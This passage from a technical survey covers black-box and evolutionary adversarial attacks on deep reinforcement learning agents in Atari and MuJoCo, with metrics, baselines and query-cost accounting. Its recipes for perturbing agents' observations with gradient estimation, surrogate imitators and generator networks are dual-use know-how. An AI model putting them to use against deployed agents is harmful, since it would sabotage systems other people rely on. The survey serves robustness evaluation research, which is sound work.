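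*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that supports both approaches. It wraps the functions that most simulators provide for resetting the game and advancing it by a step, so a tester can change the starting state after a reset or the observation after a step. In their adversarial example, Gross and colleagues used FGSM, not evolution, to attack an agent on MountainCar.

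One search-based test used evolution on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. Each candidate was a pair of numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 that set the horizontal and vertical forces on the craft at the start. The search began with random pairs, ran an episode with each, and selected the pairs with the lowest total reward. An episode counted as a failure if the craft crashed or left the screen.

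The agent landed safely from most starting conditions. The evolutionary search and a fuzzing method that keeps and varies inputs to which the agent is sensitive both found distinct clusters of failures. Random testing gave a broader picture and showed that the agent was especially unsafe when pushed downwards and to the right. Evolutionary search concentrates its trials where it has already found failures, so the number it finds is a poor estimate of how common failures are.

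Episode-level fitness is manageable here because each candidate has only two numbers. The same search over every pixel of every observation would have all the problems of computation and credit assignment described above. A failing start is weaker evidence of a fault than a successful perturbation, because some starts may be impossible for any agent. If the initial push is strong enough, no sequence of engine firings will save the craft. A tester can check for this by looking for another agent, or a planned sequence of actions, that succeeds from the same start.

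Some methods combine the two kinds of search. Gross and colleagues describe RTCA, a test for teams of cooperating agents. It uses differential evolution to choose which agents to disturb and which joint actions would hurt the team most, then perturbs those agents' observations to induce the actions. An attacker could take the same approach with an Atari agent by evolving a short list of harmful moments and actions, with the return as fitness, and using a separate search to find the pixel changes.

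## How attack success and cost are measured

Studies of attacks on Atari agents report different combinations of changed actions, lost points, altered frames, perturbation sizes and query counts. An attack can look strong by one of these measures and weak by another.

### Changed actions and lost points

The action-flip rate is the share of attacked observations on which the victim policy changes its action:

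flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[π(sᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ π(sᵢ)],

where N is the number of attacked observations and 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. It is cheap to compute, because a tester can use saved observations and never finish a game. But it gives every flip the same weight, and some flips have no effect at all. Kos and Song checked Pong's six actions by hand and found only three distinct effects: staying still, moving up and moving down. An attack that swaps one "up" action for the other raises the flip rate and leaves the paddle's movement unchanged.

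The targeted success rate is the share of attacked observations on which the policy takes the action aᵢ* that the attacker wanted:

targeted success = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[π(sᵢ + δᵢ) = aᵢ*].

This rate should be reported with a chance level. If the target is always "fire" and the agent already fires at 40% of its decisions, an attacker who does nothing scores 40%. Counting only observations where the target differs from the clean action avoids this. For robots with continuous actions, *SEBA* counts a success when one component of the action falls within a chosen interval, so the rate also depends on the interval's width.

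Neither rate measures the harm to the agent's score. Suppose an agent normally scores 200 points in an episode of 600 decisions, and two invented attacks leave the length of the episode unchanged:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions flipped | 300 (50%) | 12 (2%) |
| Return under attack | 180 | 40 |
| Points lost | 20 | 160 |
| Points lost per flip | 0.07 | 13.3 |

Attack A flips 25 times as many actions, mostly when the choice makes no difference. Attack B does eight times the damage.

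Steering the agent away from its preferred action at every step may even protect it. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove this with a small grid world where the best and worst routes both pass through the same square and leave it to the right. An attack that stops the agent from going right there also steers it away from the worst outcome, so the most harmful attacker would leave that step alone.

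Returns from real agents show a similar effect. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) tested agents under projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM-like steps. Adding the attack or making it larger sometimes raised the agent's reward, because the agent's original path through the game was not always the best.

### Putting scores on a common scale

The drop in return is R_clean − R_attack, the average return without the attack minus the average return with it. Score scales differ between games, so authors often divide the drop by the clean return and report a percentage. This works when the lowest possible score is zero, as in Breakout, but not when scores can be negative.

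Pong scores run from −21 to 21. *SEBA* lowers the return from 21 to 3, a raw drop of 86% relative to the original score. The agent still wins the game, and the 18 points it loses are only 43% of the 42-point range. A fall from 21 to −21 is a raw drop of 200%. A weak agent that falls from 2 to −1 has a raw drop of 150%, although it loses only three points, or 7% of the range.

A better measure is the share of the available loss that the attack achieves:

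D = (R_clean − R_attack) / (R_clean − R_low).

If R_low is the lowest possible score, D ranges from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst result), and is negative if the attack helps the agent. For a game without a useful minimum, R_low can be the average return of an agent that acts at random. D can then exceed 1, because a good attack can make an agent score worse than random play.

Research on training methods usually uses a related scale, on which a random agent scores 0 and an average human scores 1 (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*). For attacks, the same agent's clean return is a more useful upper reference point, because the aim is to measure how much of its skill the attack removes. Some such scale is necessary before averaging across games. Otherwise a loss of 40 points in Pong, nearly the worst possible, would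 barely affect the average compared with a loss of 2,000 in Qbert.

D still does not show how the loss occurred, because an agent that loses one life early can end with the same score as one that plays slightly worse throughout.

### Frames attacked and the size of the change

The share of frames attacked is the number of decisions at which the attacker changes the observation, divided by the number of decisions in the episode. The attack can affect this share by changing the episode's length. Six attacked decisions are 1% of a 600-decision episode, but 4% if the attack ends the game after 150. Each decision covers four emulator screens, so dividing attacked decisions by screens instead makes the share look four times smaller.

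Frame stacking can also make the share of altered images misleading, because altering only every fourth image still affects every observation. A report should therefore give both the share of altered images and the share of affected decisions. The share of altered images also doesn't reflect timing. Kos and Song's two attacks on Pong each altered about 120 frames, but their results differed because of when they altered them.

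To describe perturbation size, testers need to report L0, the number of changed values, for an attack that changes only a few pixels. For dense attacks they usually report L∞, the size of the largest change, which doesn't show how many pixels changed. L0 omits how strongly they changed, and neither measure records where they are. Testers should also state whether changing the same pixel in all four stacked images counts as one change or four.

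*SEBA* measures visibility by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns each clean and perturbed observation into a list of features. The tester then compares the two sets of lists:

FID = ‖μ_c − μ_p‖² + Tr(Σ_c + Σ_p − 2(Σ_c Σ_p)^½),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, c and p stand for clean and perturbed, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values mean that the two sets look more alike.

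FID compares whole sets of images, not each altered image with its original. If an attacker shuffled the observations of an episode, the two sets would be identical and FID would be zero, even though the agent would no longer see the current state of the game. The feature network was also trained on photographs, so its features may change little when an attack adds a false ball two pixels wide. FID usefully supplements L0 or L∞ but cannot replace them.

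### Counting queries

If the attacker makes qₜ queries at decision t, the total for an episode is Σₜ qₜ queries. This total should include the query that reads the policy's output on the clean observation, even when the attacker decides not to attack. Over a 600-decision episode, applying the entropy rule to every clean observation adds 600 queries to those used in the searches.

The average per frame depends heavily on how the author treats failures. Take ten invented frames with a cap of 400 queries. The attack succeeds on six of them after 50 queries each and fails on the other four:

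- The mean over successes is 50.
- The mean over all frames is (6 × 50 + 4 × 400) / 10 = 190.
- The cost per successful flip is 1,900 / 6, or about 317.

Suppose a better attack also solves two of the difficult frames, after 350 queries each. The success rate rises from 60% to 80%, and the mean over all frames falls to 180 queries. But the mean over successes rises from 50 to 125, so reporting only that mean makes the better attack look worse. The median over all ten frames is 50 for both attacks.

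The mean over all frames also has a weakness, because it depends on the query cap. If the original attack had a cap of 1,000 and still failed on the same four frames, its mean would be 430. Query counts can only be compared if the success rate and the cap are reported with them.

Some attacks make most of their queries in advance. If preparation takes Q_train queries and each attacked episode takes Q_episode, the average cost over K episodes is

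Q_train / K + Q_episode.

A genetic search that attacks every decision in a 600-decision episode could use up to 240,000 queries. *SEBA* uses 400,000 queries for training, which is more than the genetic search could use in one such episode but fewer than it could use in two. Which attack needs fewer queries therefore depends on how many episodes the attacker will target.

Attacks also use resources other than victim queries. *SEBA* separately counts the steps that the attacker plays in the game during training. The two counts can differ because a query on a saved observation does not advance the game. Qiaoben and colleagues' strongest attack first trains a separate policy to score as badly as possible, which takes a million steps on Atari but no victim queries. An attacker who learns by watching needs recorded episodes, but may not need any queries or steps of its own.

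Elapsed time matters if the game does not pause. The agent chooses an action 15 times a second, so an attack that makes 400 queries per action would need to make 6,000 a second. If it runs a population of ten through the network as one batch, it needs 40 rounds per action and has about 1.7 milliseconds for each, including the time to select and vary the candidates. Elapsed time depends on the hardware and on batching, so it cannot replace a query count, but a query count omits the time the search algorithm takes.

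### Success within a budget

A curve avoids the choice of a single average. For each number of queries q, it shows

S(q) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[the attack succeeds on observation i within q queries].

In the original ten-frame example, S(q) is zero up to 49 queries, rises to 60% at 50 and stays there until the cap, so the last 350 queries on each difficult frame produced no further successes.

*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, plots success against queries for attacks that use the victim's scores. For attacks that use only the predicted label, it plots the distance between the original and altered images instead. Those attacks start from a misclassified image, so their success rate is always 100%.

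Dong and colleagues describe two ways to compare search methods. One is to give each method the same number of queries and see which achieves more (a fixed-budget comparison). The other is to set a level of success and see which method reaches it with fewer queries (a fixed-target comparison).

Success within a fixed query budget and the number of queries needed to reach a target success rate can rank attacks differently. Suppose attack A flips 50% of actions within 50 queries and 60% within 400, while attack B flips 20% within 50, 50% within 200 and 90% within 400. A has the higher success rate with a budget of 50 queries, but B does with a budget of 400. A reaches a 50% target with a quarter as many queries as B, but only B reaches 80% within 400 queries.

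For an attack on a whole episode, the vertical axis should show the return. This curve takes more work to measure because each budget needs its own episodes. A smaller budget would flip fewer actions and lead the agent to different screens.

### Random noise as a baseline

An attack may lower the agent's return even if its search contributes little, because agents can be sensitive to any disturbance. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, with an attacker who can only watch the agent play and alter what it sees. The attacker has no copy of the game and does not know the victim's weights, design or training method.

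Zhao and colleagues tested agents trained with DQN, A2C and Rainbow on Pong, Space Invaders and Cartpole, a simple task in which a cart balances a pole. Their attack is a transfer attack, and runs as follows:

1. The attacker records 500 episodes of the victim's observations and actions.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate, a sequence-to-sequence network of the kind used in machine translation. It takes in recent observations, recent actions and the current observation, and predicts either the next action or the next ten.
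3. To choose how much history to include, the attacker briefly trains surrogates with histories of up to 50 steps and keeps the length that predicts best.
4. During play, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to compute an FGSM or PGD perturbation of the current observation. Earlier images in the agent's memory stay as they were.
5. The victim receives the altered observation, and the attacker repeats the process at the next step.

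The surrogates predicted a DQN agent's next action with 97% accuracy on Pong, 86% on Space Invaders and 93% on Cartpole. For sequences of ten actions, accuracy was 97%, 82% and 83%, respectively. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019), the attacker similarly trains an imitator on the victim's observed actions. If the actions are hidden, the attacker instead trains a network to predict the next screen or the future reward.

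Zhao and colleagues compared their perturbations with Gaussian noise of the same L2 size over 20 runs. On Cartpole, the crafted perturbations changed more actions than noise did, but they did not lower the score significantly more in any of the three games. An L2 size of 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail, while Space Invaders required at least 4.0. The results varied widely with when in the game the attack began, since an agent far from danger has time to recover.

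The finding shows in a real experiment that flip rate and lost return can diverge. The surrogate is a plausible cause. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it no longer predicts the agent's behavior well once the attack pushes the agent into unfamiliar situations, because the recordings contain only normal play. Consistent with this, their attack became less effective after it began.

Attackers with gradients have done much better than noise, so the comparison does not show that noise generally works at least as well as crafted perturbations. On Pong, Kos and Song's A3C agent coped with uniform noise of up to 0.02 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale and played badly only at 0.05 and above, while FGSM did serious damage at 0.001. The first version of Zhao and colleagues' paper extended the criticism to earlier attacks, but the abstract and introduction of a later version limit the result to the paper's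 own black-box setting.

Qiaoben and colleagues provide a more direct test, comparing noise with their own crafted attack at equal L2 size on four Atari games. Their attack uses PGD to make the victim imitate a policy trained to score badly. The table gives average returns for DQN agents over five episodes, and its last column divides the return lost to noise by the return lost to the crafted attack.

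| Game | Clean | Random noise | Crafted attack | Noise loss as share of crafted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402 | 7,380 | 14 | 22% |
| Pong | 20.5 | 19.9 | −21.0 | 1% |
| Space Invaders | 509 | 217 | 0 | 57% |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 976 | 7 | 57% |

The crafted attack lowered scores more than noise did in every game, but on Space Invaders and BeamRider noise alone caused more than half as much loss. Without the noise results, a reader would credit the attack's calculations with damage that noise can also cause. For A2C and PPO agents, noise never caused more than 29% as much loss as the attack, and on Qbert the A2C agent scored slightly higher with noise than without.

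The studies differ most on Pong. Noise with an L2 size of 0.8, spread evenly over an 84×84 image, changes a typical pixel by about 0.0095. If Zhao and colleagues measured this size on the 0-to-1 scale, their DQN agent failed under noise about as strong as Kos and Song's A3C agent and Qiaoben and colleagues' A2C agent withstood. The training methods or the particular networks may account for this difference. Either way, a tester has to measure the effect of noise on the agent under attack rather than rely on another study's figure.

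Zhao and colleagues argue that crafted perturbations still have an advantage in a "time-bomb" attack, where the attacker alters one observation to change the agent's action several steps later. With an L∞ cap of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels, PGD changed the A2C agent's later actions in Space Invaders in 79% to 89% of cases, for delays of one to nine steps. Against Rainbow on Pong, the rate was only 6% to 28%.

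The table of these results has no row for noise, which is needed as a baseline for this measure. Once a single action changes, the game takes a different course, and later actions differ even without further interference. If an agent used six actions equally often, its actions at two unrelated moments would differ 83% of the time. The high figures for A2C are therefore consistent with an attack that disturbs the game only once, at an arbitrary time.

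### Controls for an evolutionary attack

Unlike a single draw of random noise, an evolved perturbation comes from trying many candidates and using the results to choose new ones. Two controls are needed to separate the effect of trying many candidates from the effect of using the results.

The noise control applies one random perturbation at each attacked decision, without any search. Its size must match the attack's in the norm that limits the attack. For a one-pixel attack, the control therefore sets one random pixel to a random grey level. Changing one pixel from black to white has an L2 size of 1. Gaussian noise of the same L2 size would alter all 7,056 pixels of an image by about three grey levels each, so it would not show what changing one random pixel can do.

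The search control is a random search with the same encoding, query cap, fitness and stopping rule as the evolutionary attack, but it draws every candidate independently. The "naive" attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) is closely similar. At each decision, it samples noise several times and applies the sample with the worst estimated value. To match an evolutionary attack that uses margin fitness, the control would instead keep the sample with the highest margin.

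With both controls, the total loss splits into three parts:

R_clean − R_evolved = (R_clean − R_noise) + (R_noise − R_random) + (R_random − R_evolved).

Suppose an agent's return is 200 without an attack, 170 with noise, 60 with random search and 40 with evolution. Of the 160 points lost to the evolutionary attack, 30 come from disturbing the agent, 110 from trying many candidates and only 20 from evolving them. The attack would still be dangerous, but the result would give little support to a claim about genetic algorithms.

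If the evolutionary attack uses a warm start, random search should test the same earlier perturbation first. Otherwise, the benefit of the warm start will be mistaken for a benefit of evolution. Both searches should also follow the same timing rule. They cannot attack exactly the same frames, because the games diverge after the first flipped action, so the tester should report how many frames each attacked. A further control that attacks the same number of randomly chosen frames would measure the effect of the timing rule.

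### How much results vary

The return under attack varies for several reasons. Networks trained from different starting weights have different weaknesses, the evolutionary search is random, and the game and the agent's choices may be random as well. Playing more episodes with one network averages out only some of this. If returns vary between networks with standard deviation σ_net and between episodes with σ_ep, the average over K networks with E episodes each has variance

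σ_net² / K + σ_ep² / (KE).

If scores have a standard deviation of 40 points between networks (σ_net) and 60 points between episodes with the same network (σ_ep), thirty episodes with one network give a standard error of about 41 points. Splitting the thirty episodes evenly among five networks reduces it to about 21. With only one network, more episodes could never reduce the standard error below 40.

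Atari also has the opposite problem of too little variation. The emulator is deterministic, so a policy that always takes its most probable action plays the same game every time, and thirty clean runs all give the same result.

Sticky actions address this. At each emulator screen, the action that takes effect is

Aₜ = the agent's new action with probability 1 − ς, or the previous action with probability ς.

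Machado and colleagues set ς to 0.25 and tested sticky actions on the Brute, an algorithm that memorises good action sequences and ignores the screen. Its score fell from 6,909 to 308 on Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 on Space Invaders. DQN's scores changed much less, from 3,501 to 3,123 on Asterix and from 673 to 687 on Space Invaders. Sticky actions should likewise expose an attack that works only on one exact sequence of screens.

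Sticky actions do little to block individual flips. The old action persists through all four screens of a decision with probability 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, so a flipped action almost always takes effect, on average a third of a screen late. The tester also needs to measure the clean return with sticky actions on, or the comparison will mix their effect with the attack's.

Random starts are a weaker remedy. Machado and colleagues point out that if each game begins with a random number of idle steps, everything after the start is still deterministic, and the idle steps have no effect on Freeway. Starting from a position in a human's game gives more variety but changes the scale of the scores, because an agent that joins a game of Pong late can no longer reach 21.

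The flip rate can be misleading when a policy samples its actions. If the action probabilities are 0.50, 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01, two actions sampled from the same clean observation differ with probability 1 − Σpᵢ², or 55%, so comparing one sampled action before the attack with one after it would give a flip rate of 55% even if the attack did nothing. Testers can instead compare the most probable actions, or report how much probability the attack moves, ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − pᵢ′|, where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after. An attack that changed the probabilities in this example to 0.46, 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01 would change the most probable action but move only 4% of the probability.

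Published error bars are hard to compare because they measure different things. Zhao and colleagues show one standard deviation over 20 runs, which describes the spread of individual results. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* gives the standard error of the average over 20 runs, which is about 4.5 times smaller than the standard deviation for the same data and describes the uncertainty of that average.

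To test how misleading results from a few runs can be, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples to imitate studies with the usual three to ten runs. Median scores varied enough between these samples to change the ranking of algorithms. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs, and a 10% improvement took about 100.

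They recommend an interval instead of a single figure, calculated by a stratified bootstrap. For an attack tested on several victim networks in each of several games, it would work like this:

1. For each game, draw as many networks as the experiment used, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the average normalised loss D over all the networks drawn.
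3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

To compare an attack with noise, the tester should apply both to every network and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their effects. Variation between networks then largely cancels out. Separate intervals for the attack and the noise can overlap even when one is consistently stronger.

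The average in step 2 can be an interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of results and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues prefer it because a few extreme games can dominate an ordinary mean, while a median does not change even if nearly half the scores are zero. But the interquartile mean can leave out a game in which an attack fails completely, so they also plot the share of runs above each score. For attacks, such a plot would show whether an average loss of 50% comes from moderate harm in every game or a total loss of score in half of them.

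The bootstrap cannot make up for very small samples. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three, and pooling 26 games helped. Small samples are a bigger problem with a single game. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculated several kinds of 95% interval from ten runs of DQN on a simple navigation task, and four of them missed the average of 250 runs. On that task, about 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals and about 30 gave an accurate average. These figures come from training experiments, but the five episodes per attack in Qiaoben and colleagues' Atari tests are few by these standards. The largest differences in those tests are too big to be explained by chance variation between episodes, but the tests do not show how other networks would fare.

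### What a comparable report must state

For evolutionary search in general, Dong and colleagues list the target system, threat model, cost unit, total budget, stopping condition and number of independent runs among the details of a complete evaluation. A report on an Atari attack needs to give:

- **Victim:** the game, training method, number of separately trained networks, and whether the policy samples its actions.
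- **Game settings:** sticky actions, starting positions, and full-game scores without reward clipping.
- **Access:** what the attacker reads from the policy, and whether the attacker changes images before or after stacking.
- **Perturbation:** the norm, cap and pixel scale, and the share of images and decisions affected.
- **Success:** the flip rate, and the clean and attacked returns in points as well as on a normalised scale.
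- **Cost:** queries per frame with failures included, the cap, queries per episode, training queries, steps of play and time.
- **Controls:** matched noise, and random search with the same number of queries.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of networks and episodes, and an interval for the difference between the attack and each control.

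## How evolutionary attacks compare with other black-box attacks

Qu and colleagues' genetic attack on Atari agents changes a few pixels by a large amount. Most other black-box attacks limit how much any pixel can change but not how many pixels change. Comparing their results with the genetic attack's therefore reflects differences in the kind of perturbation as well as in the method of finding it.

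### Estimating the gradient with queries

An attacker with score-based access can estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would calculate. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this against DQN agents. They chose the action with the lowest Q-value as the target and defined a loss L that falls as the agent comes to prefer that action. For each pixel i they used finite differences,

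∂L/∂sᵢ ≈ [L(s + h·eᵢ) − L(s − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where h is a small step and eᵢ changes pixel i alone. The attacker then perturbs the image as in FGSM, with the estimate in place of the true gradient. Two queries per pixel come to 14,112 for one 84×84 image.

To save queries, Pan and colleagues sample the pixels adaptively:

1. The attacker picks some pixels at random and estimates the gradient at each.
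2. The attacker keeps the pixels where the gradient's magnitude is at least a threshold θ.
3. The attacker estimates the gradient at the neighbours of those pixels.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds and treats the gradient everywhere else as zero.

This works if influential pixels lie close together, which is plausible because convolutional filters process the image in patches. Pan and colleagues prove that adaptive sampling finds influential pixels at a higher rate than random sampling whenever p₁ < 1 − P, where P is the share of influential pixels in a random sample and p₁ is the probability that a pixel just above the threshold has a neighbour below the threshold. If P is 10% and p₁ is 40%, more than 60% of the estimates after the first round fall on influential pixels.

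Saving queries this way makes the gradient estimate somewhat less accurate. If the search finds all S influential pixels among d, the total error in the gradient is at most S·C·h² + (d − S)·θ, where C is a constant. The first term comes from using a finite step h, and the second from treating the remaining pixels' gradients as zero. A higher threshold θ saves queries but increases the second term.

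The query counts come from TORCS, a driving simulator, with an L∞ cap of 0.05. Returns cover the first 500 frames.

| Attack on TORCS | Queries per image | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 571.4 |
| Adaptive sampling, 10 rounds | 1,233 | 220.6 |
| Adaptive sampling, 20 rounds | 2,042 | 89.8 |
| Adaptive sampling, 40 rounds | 3,513 | 43.2 |
| Full finite differences | 14,112 | 11.9 |
| White-box FGSM | not applicable | 5.8 |

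Forty rounds did most of the damage that full finite differences did, with a quarter as many queries. Even ten rounds require three times the genetic attack's limit of 400 queries.

Pan and colleagues used a much smaller cap of 0.005 when attacking DQN agents on the Atari games Pong and Enduro. Their reported returns also cover only 500 frames, so the unattacked Pong score is 6 rather than 21.

| Attack | Pong | Enduro |
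|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 43 |
| White-box FGSM | −14 | 2 |
| Transfer from a substitute | −14 | 5 |
| Full finite differences | −13 | 2 |
| One reused perturbation | −9 | 27 |

Full finite differences and the transfer attack both almost matched the white-box attack. Finite differences made 14,112 queries per frame, while the transfer attack made none, but finite differences did only three points better on Enduro and no better on Pong. The queries would be worth making only for an attacker who has no copy of the game to train a substitute on, or whose substitute transfers badly.

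### Reusing one estimate over time

The last row of the Atari table shows a version of the attack that needs fewer queries because it reuses one universal perturbation. The attacker watches the first 60 frames of an episode and selects the 12 on which the Q-values vary most between actions. The attacker then estimates the gradient on those 12 with 100 rounds of adaptive sampling, averages the estimates, and adds the resulting perturbation to every later frame.

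Preparation takes about 71,000 queries, at roughly 5,900 per frame. Running the genetic attack on all 500 frames could take 200,000 queries, and full finite differences would take 7.1 million. Using fewer queries makes the attack weaker on Atari. Raising the cap to 0.01 lowered the Enduro score from 27 to 11 but left the Pong score at −9.

In TORCS, the attack's effect depended on which frames were perturbed. When Pan and colleagues used full finite differences on the 12 frames with the most varied Q-values, the return fell to 30. It fell only to 303 when they used the 12 frames with the least varied Q-values. Random noise of the same size did no harm, so the damage came from the pattern of the perturbation.

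A perturbation reused across frames also needs a more accurate estimate than one made for a single frame. Forty rounds were enough when the attacker made a new perturbation for every frame, but with a reused perturbation, 40 rounds still left the agent with a return of 334. With 100 rounds, the return fell to 29.

Pan and colleagues also printed a perturbation made this way and placed it in front of a small wheeled robot. It made the robot take the attacker's intended action at 50% of viewing angles, compared with 55% for a white-box version.

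### Local random search

SimBA (2019) and Square Attack (2020) are score-based attacks on image classifiers that never estimate a gradient. SimBA picks a random direction, such as a single pixel, and adds a fixed amount. If this doesn't lower the victim's confidence in its original answer, SimBA tries subtracting the same amount. It keeps whichever change helps, then tries another direction. Square Attack changes a randomly placed square block as far as the L∞ cap allows, keeps the change if it helps, and uses smaller squares as the search goes on.

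Both methods closely resemble the (1+1)-ES and differ from it mainly in how they vary the current perturbation. If "random search" outperforms "evolution", the reason may therefore be the shape of the mutations more than any difference in principle.

*SEBA* reports results for SimBA and Square Attack on five image-based robot-control tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo. Every attack had an L∞ cap of 8/255. SimBA used 400 queries per step, and Square Attack used 202. On Walker Walk, SimBA cut the return from 944 to 69, Square Attack cut it to 752, and white-box PGD cut it to 343. SimBA beat PGD on four of the five tasks, while Square Attack had almost no effect on one task.

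SimBA's 400 queries equal the genetic attack's cap, so a simple search can do serious damage with that budget. But the figures for SimBA and Square Attack come only from MuJoCo. *SEBA* leaves both out of its Atari experiments, where the number of queries needed could be quite different. A MuJoCo policy outputs continuous forces, so any shift in the output changes the robot's movement slightly, whereas an Atari agent's behaviour changes only when another action scores higher than the one it preferred.

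### Watching the agent without querying it

An attacker who cannot choose what the victim sees during preparation can still record what passes between the victim and the game. Inkawhich and colleagues assume that this attacker has no copy of the game either. The attacker always sees the screens, and may or may not see the actions and rewards. In each case, the attacker trains a network on a related task and uses its gradients to perturb the victim's observations:

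- With screens and actions, an *imitator* learns to predict the victim's next action.
- With screens and rewards, an *assessor* learns to predict the future reward.
- With screens alone, a *psychic* learns to predict the next screen. The victim's own paddle or submarine moves according to its choices, so this network indirectly learns something about the policy.

Preparing the attack requires no queries, but it does require observing the agent at length. Inkawhich and colleagues collected 100,000 decisions at a time, trained on each set for 30 passes in batches of 64, and repeated this until they reached 2.5 million training iterations. If one iteration is one batch, that takes about 53 sets, or 5.3 million decisions, which is about four days of play for an agent making 15 decisions a second.

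Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DQN and PPO agents playing Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. They used only agents whose training had also included noise, because small random noise alone badly hurt agents trained on clean screens. This makes their evidence more convincing than an attack on ordinary agents without a noise baseline, because the agents' failures are less likely to come from sensitivity to any noise.

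The imitator did about as much damage in every game as a full substitute agent trained on the game itself. The assessor generally needed larger perturbations to do the same. The psychic was usually the weakest, except on Breakout, where it roughly matched the imitator. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this exception to Breakout's predictability, since nothing on the screen moves independently of the ball and the player. They report these results as curves, without summary numbers.

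An iterative version of the gradient attack did no better than the single-step version, probably because it fitted the perturbation too closely to the proxy network. A genetic search on a proxy could fail in the same way. Searching on the victim avoids this problem because every query tests a candidate perturbation on the network under attack.

An attacker that sees the screens, actions and rewards can also choose when to attack. One network predicts the next screen for each action, the assessor estimates the value of each predicted screen, and the attacker acts when those values differ widely. This worked better than random timing but worse than using a substitute agent's action preferences. An evolutionary attacker with score-based access needs none of these networks for timing, because it can see the victim's action probabilities.

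### Training a network to attack

An attacker can also train a network to turn clean observations into altered ones. Training takes a lot of resources, but the attacker then doesn't need to query the agent during the attack.

*Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and Sun, 2022) describes an attack called advRL-GAN. An encoder compresses the observation into a short list of numbers and adds a learned offset, and a generator turns the result back into a full observation. A discriminator, trained to distinguish real observations from altered ones, pushes the generator towards realistic images. The victim acts on the altered observation, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's.

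Yu and Sun's attack uses an extra training loss to steer the victim towards the action it ranks lowest on the clean observation. The attacker therefore needs to know which action the victim ranks lowest as well as which one it chooses, but needs no other information about the network. Training takes about 1.6 million queries, because each of the 800,000 steps queries the victim twice, once with a clean observation to find the lowest-ranked action and once with an altered one to get the victim's response.

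Yu and Sun attacked A3C agents with advRL-GAN and averaged the results over ten trials. The return fell from 346 to 38 on Breakout, from 20.6 to −12.1 on Pong, and from 3,260 to 1,767 on Chopper Command. The best transfer attack they tested lowered the return to 44 on Breakout and 1,890 on Chopper Command, so advRL-GAN clearly outperformed the transfer attacks only on Pong, where none of them brought the score below 19.5.

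That Pong result seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, whose transfer attack did as much damage as white-box FGSM. The perturbation caps may explain the difference, since Yu and Sun's FGSM-based attacks on Pong used caps of 0.001 and 0.003, while Pan and colleagues used 0.005. Yu and Sun's substitutes also had different network designs from the victim. A transfer attack's strength can depend heavily on both the cap and the substitute's design, so beating one transfer baseline does not show that an attack would beat a stronger one.

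advRL-GAN's training also appears delicate. Removing any one of its three auxiliary losses brought the agent's Pong score back to about 20, its level without an attack.

Yu and Sun measure the average change per input value, which was 0.000155 on Pong. If the average covers all 28,224 values, the total change is about 4.4, slightly more than turning four values from black to white. Their images show the changes concentrated around the paddle. The total change from advRL-GAN on Pong is therefore close to that of a one-pixel attack that alters the same pixel in all four stacked images, although advRL-GAN does not limit the number of pixels it changes.

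### OPTIMAL and PA-AD

OPTIMAL is *SEBA*'s name for the adversary trained by reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. In principle, it can find the strongest possible attack without access to the victim's weights.

In practice, the size of the image makes it hard to train an attacker by trial and error. A victim playing an Atari game chooses among at most 18 actions, but the attacker has to choose a value for every pixel, so training is slow and the training signal is weak. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) therefore recommends this method, which it calls SA-RL, for black-box attacks on agents with fairly small inputs.

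The same paper introduces PA-AD, which has two parts. A director, trained by reinforcement learning, selects how the victim's choice of action should change, so it only has to search over the game's few actions. An actor then uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation that produces this change, which requires white-box access.

A genetic search could in principle replace PA-AD's actor and make the attack black-box, but it would need an enormous number of queries. PA-AD trained for two million steps in *SEBA*'s Atari tests, so at 400 queries per step, the genetic search would need up to 800 million queries.

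### SEBA: a critic, a generator and a world model

*SEBA*, released in November 2025, avoids both the white-box actor and the trial-and-error search over pixels. The attacker can see the victim's actions and the game's rewards but not the victim's probabilities, Q-values or weights. The attack has these main parts:

- **The shadow critic** estimates how much reward the victim will collect after seeing an altered observation s′ and taking action a. Its training target is y = r + γ E[Q(s′ₙₑₓₜ, a′)], where r is the immediate reward, γ the discount and a′ the victim's action on the next altered observation.
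- **The generator** takes in a clean observation and outputs a perturbation within ±8/255 per pixel.
- **The discriminator** pushes the generator towards less visible changes, as in advRL-GAN.
- **The world model** learns to predict the next screen and reward, so that part of the training can take place in simulation.

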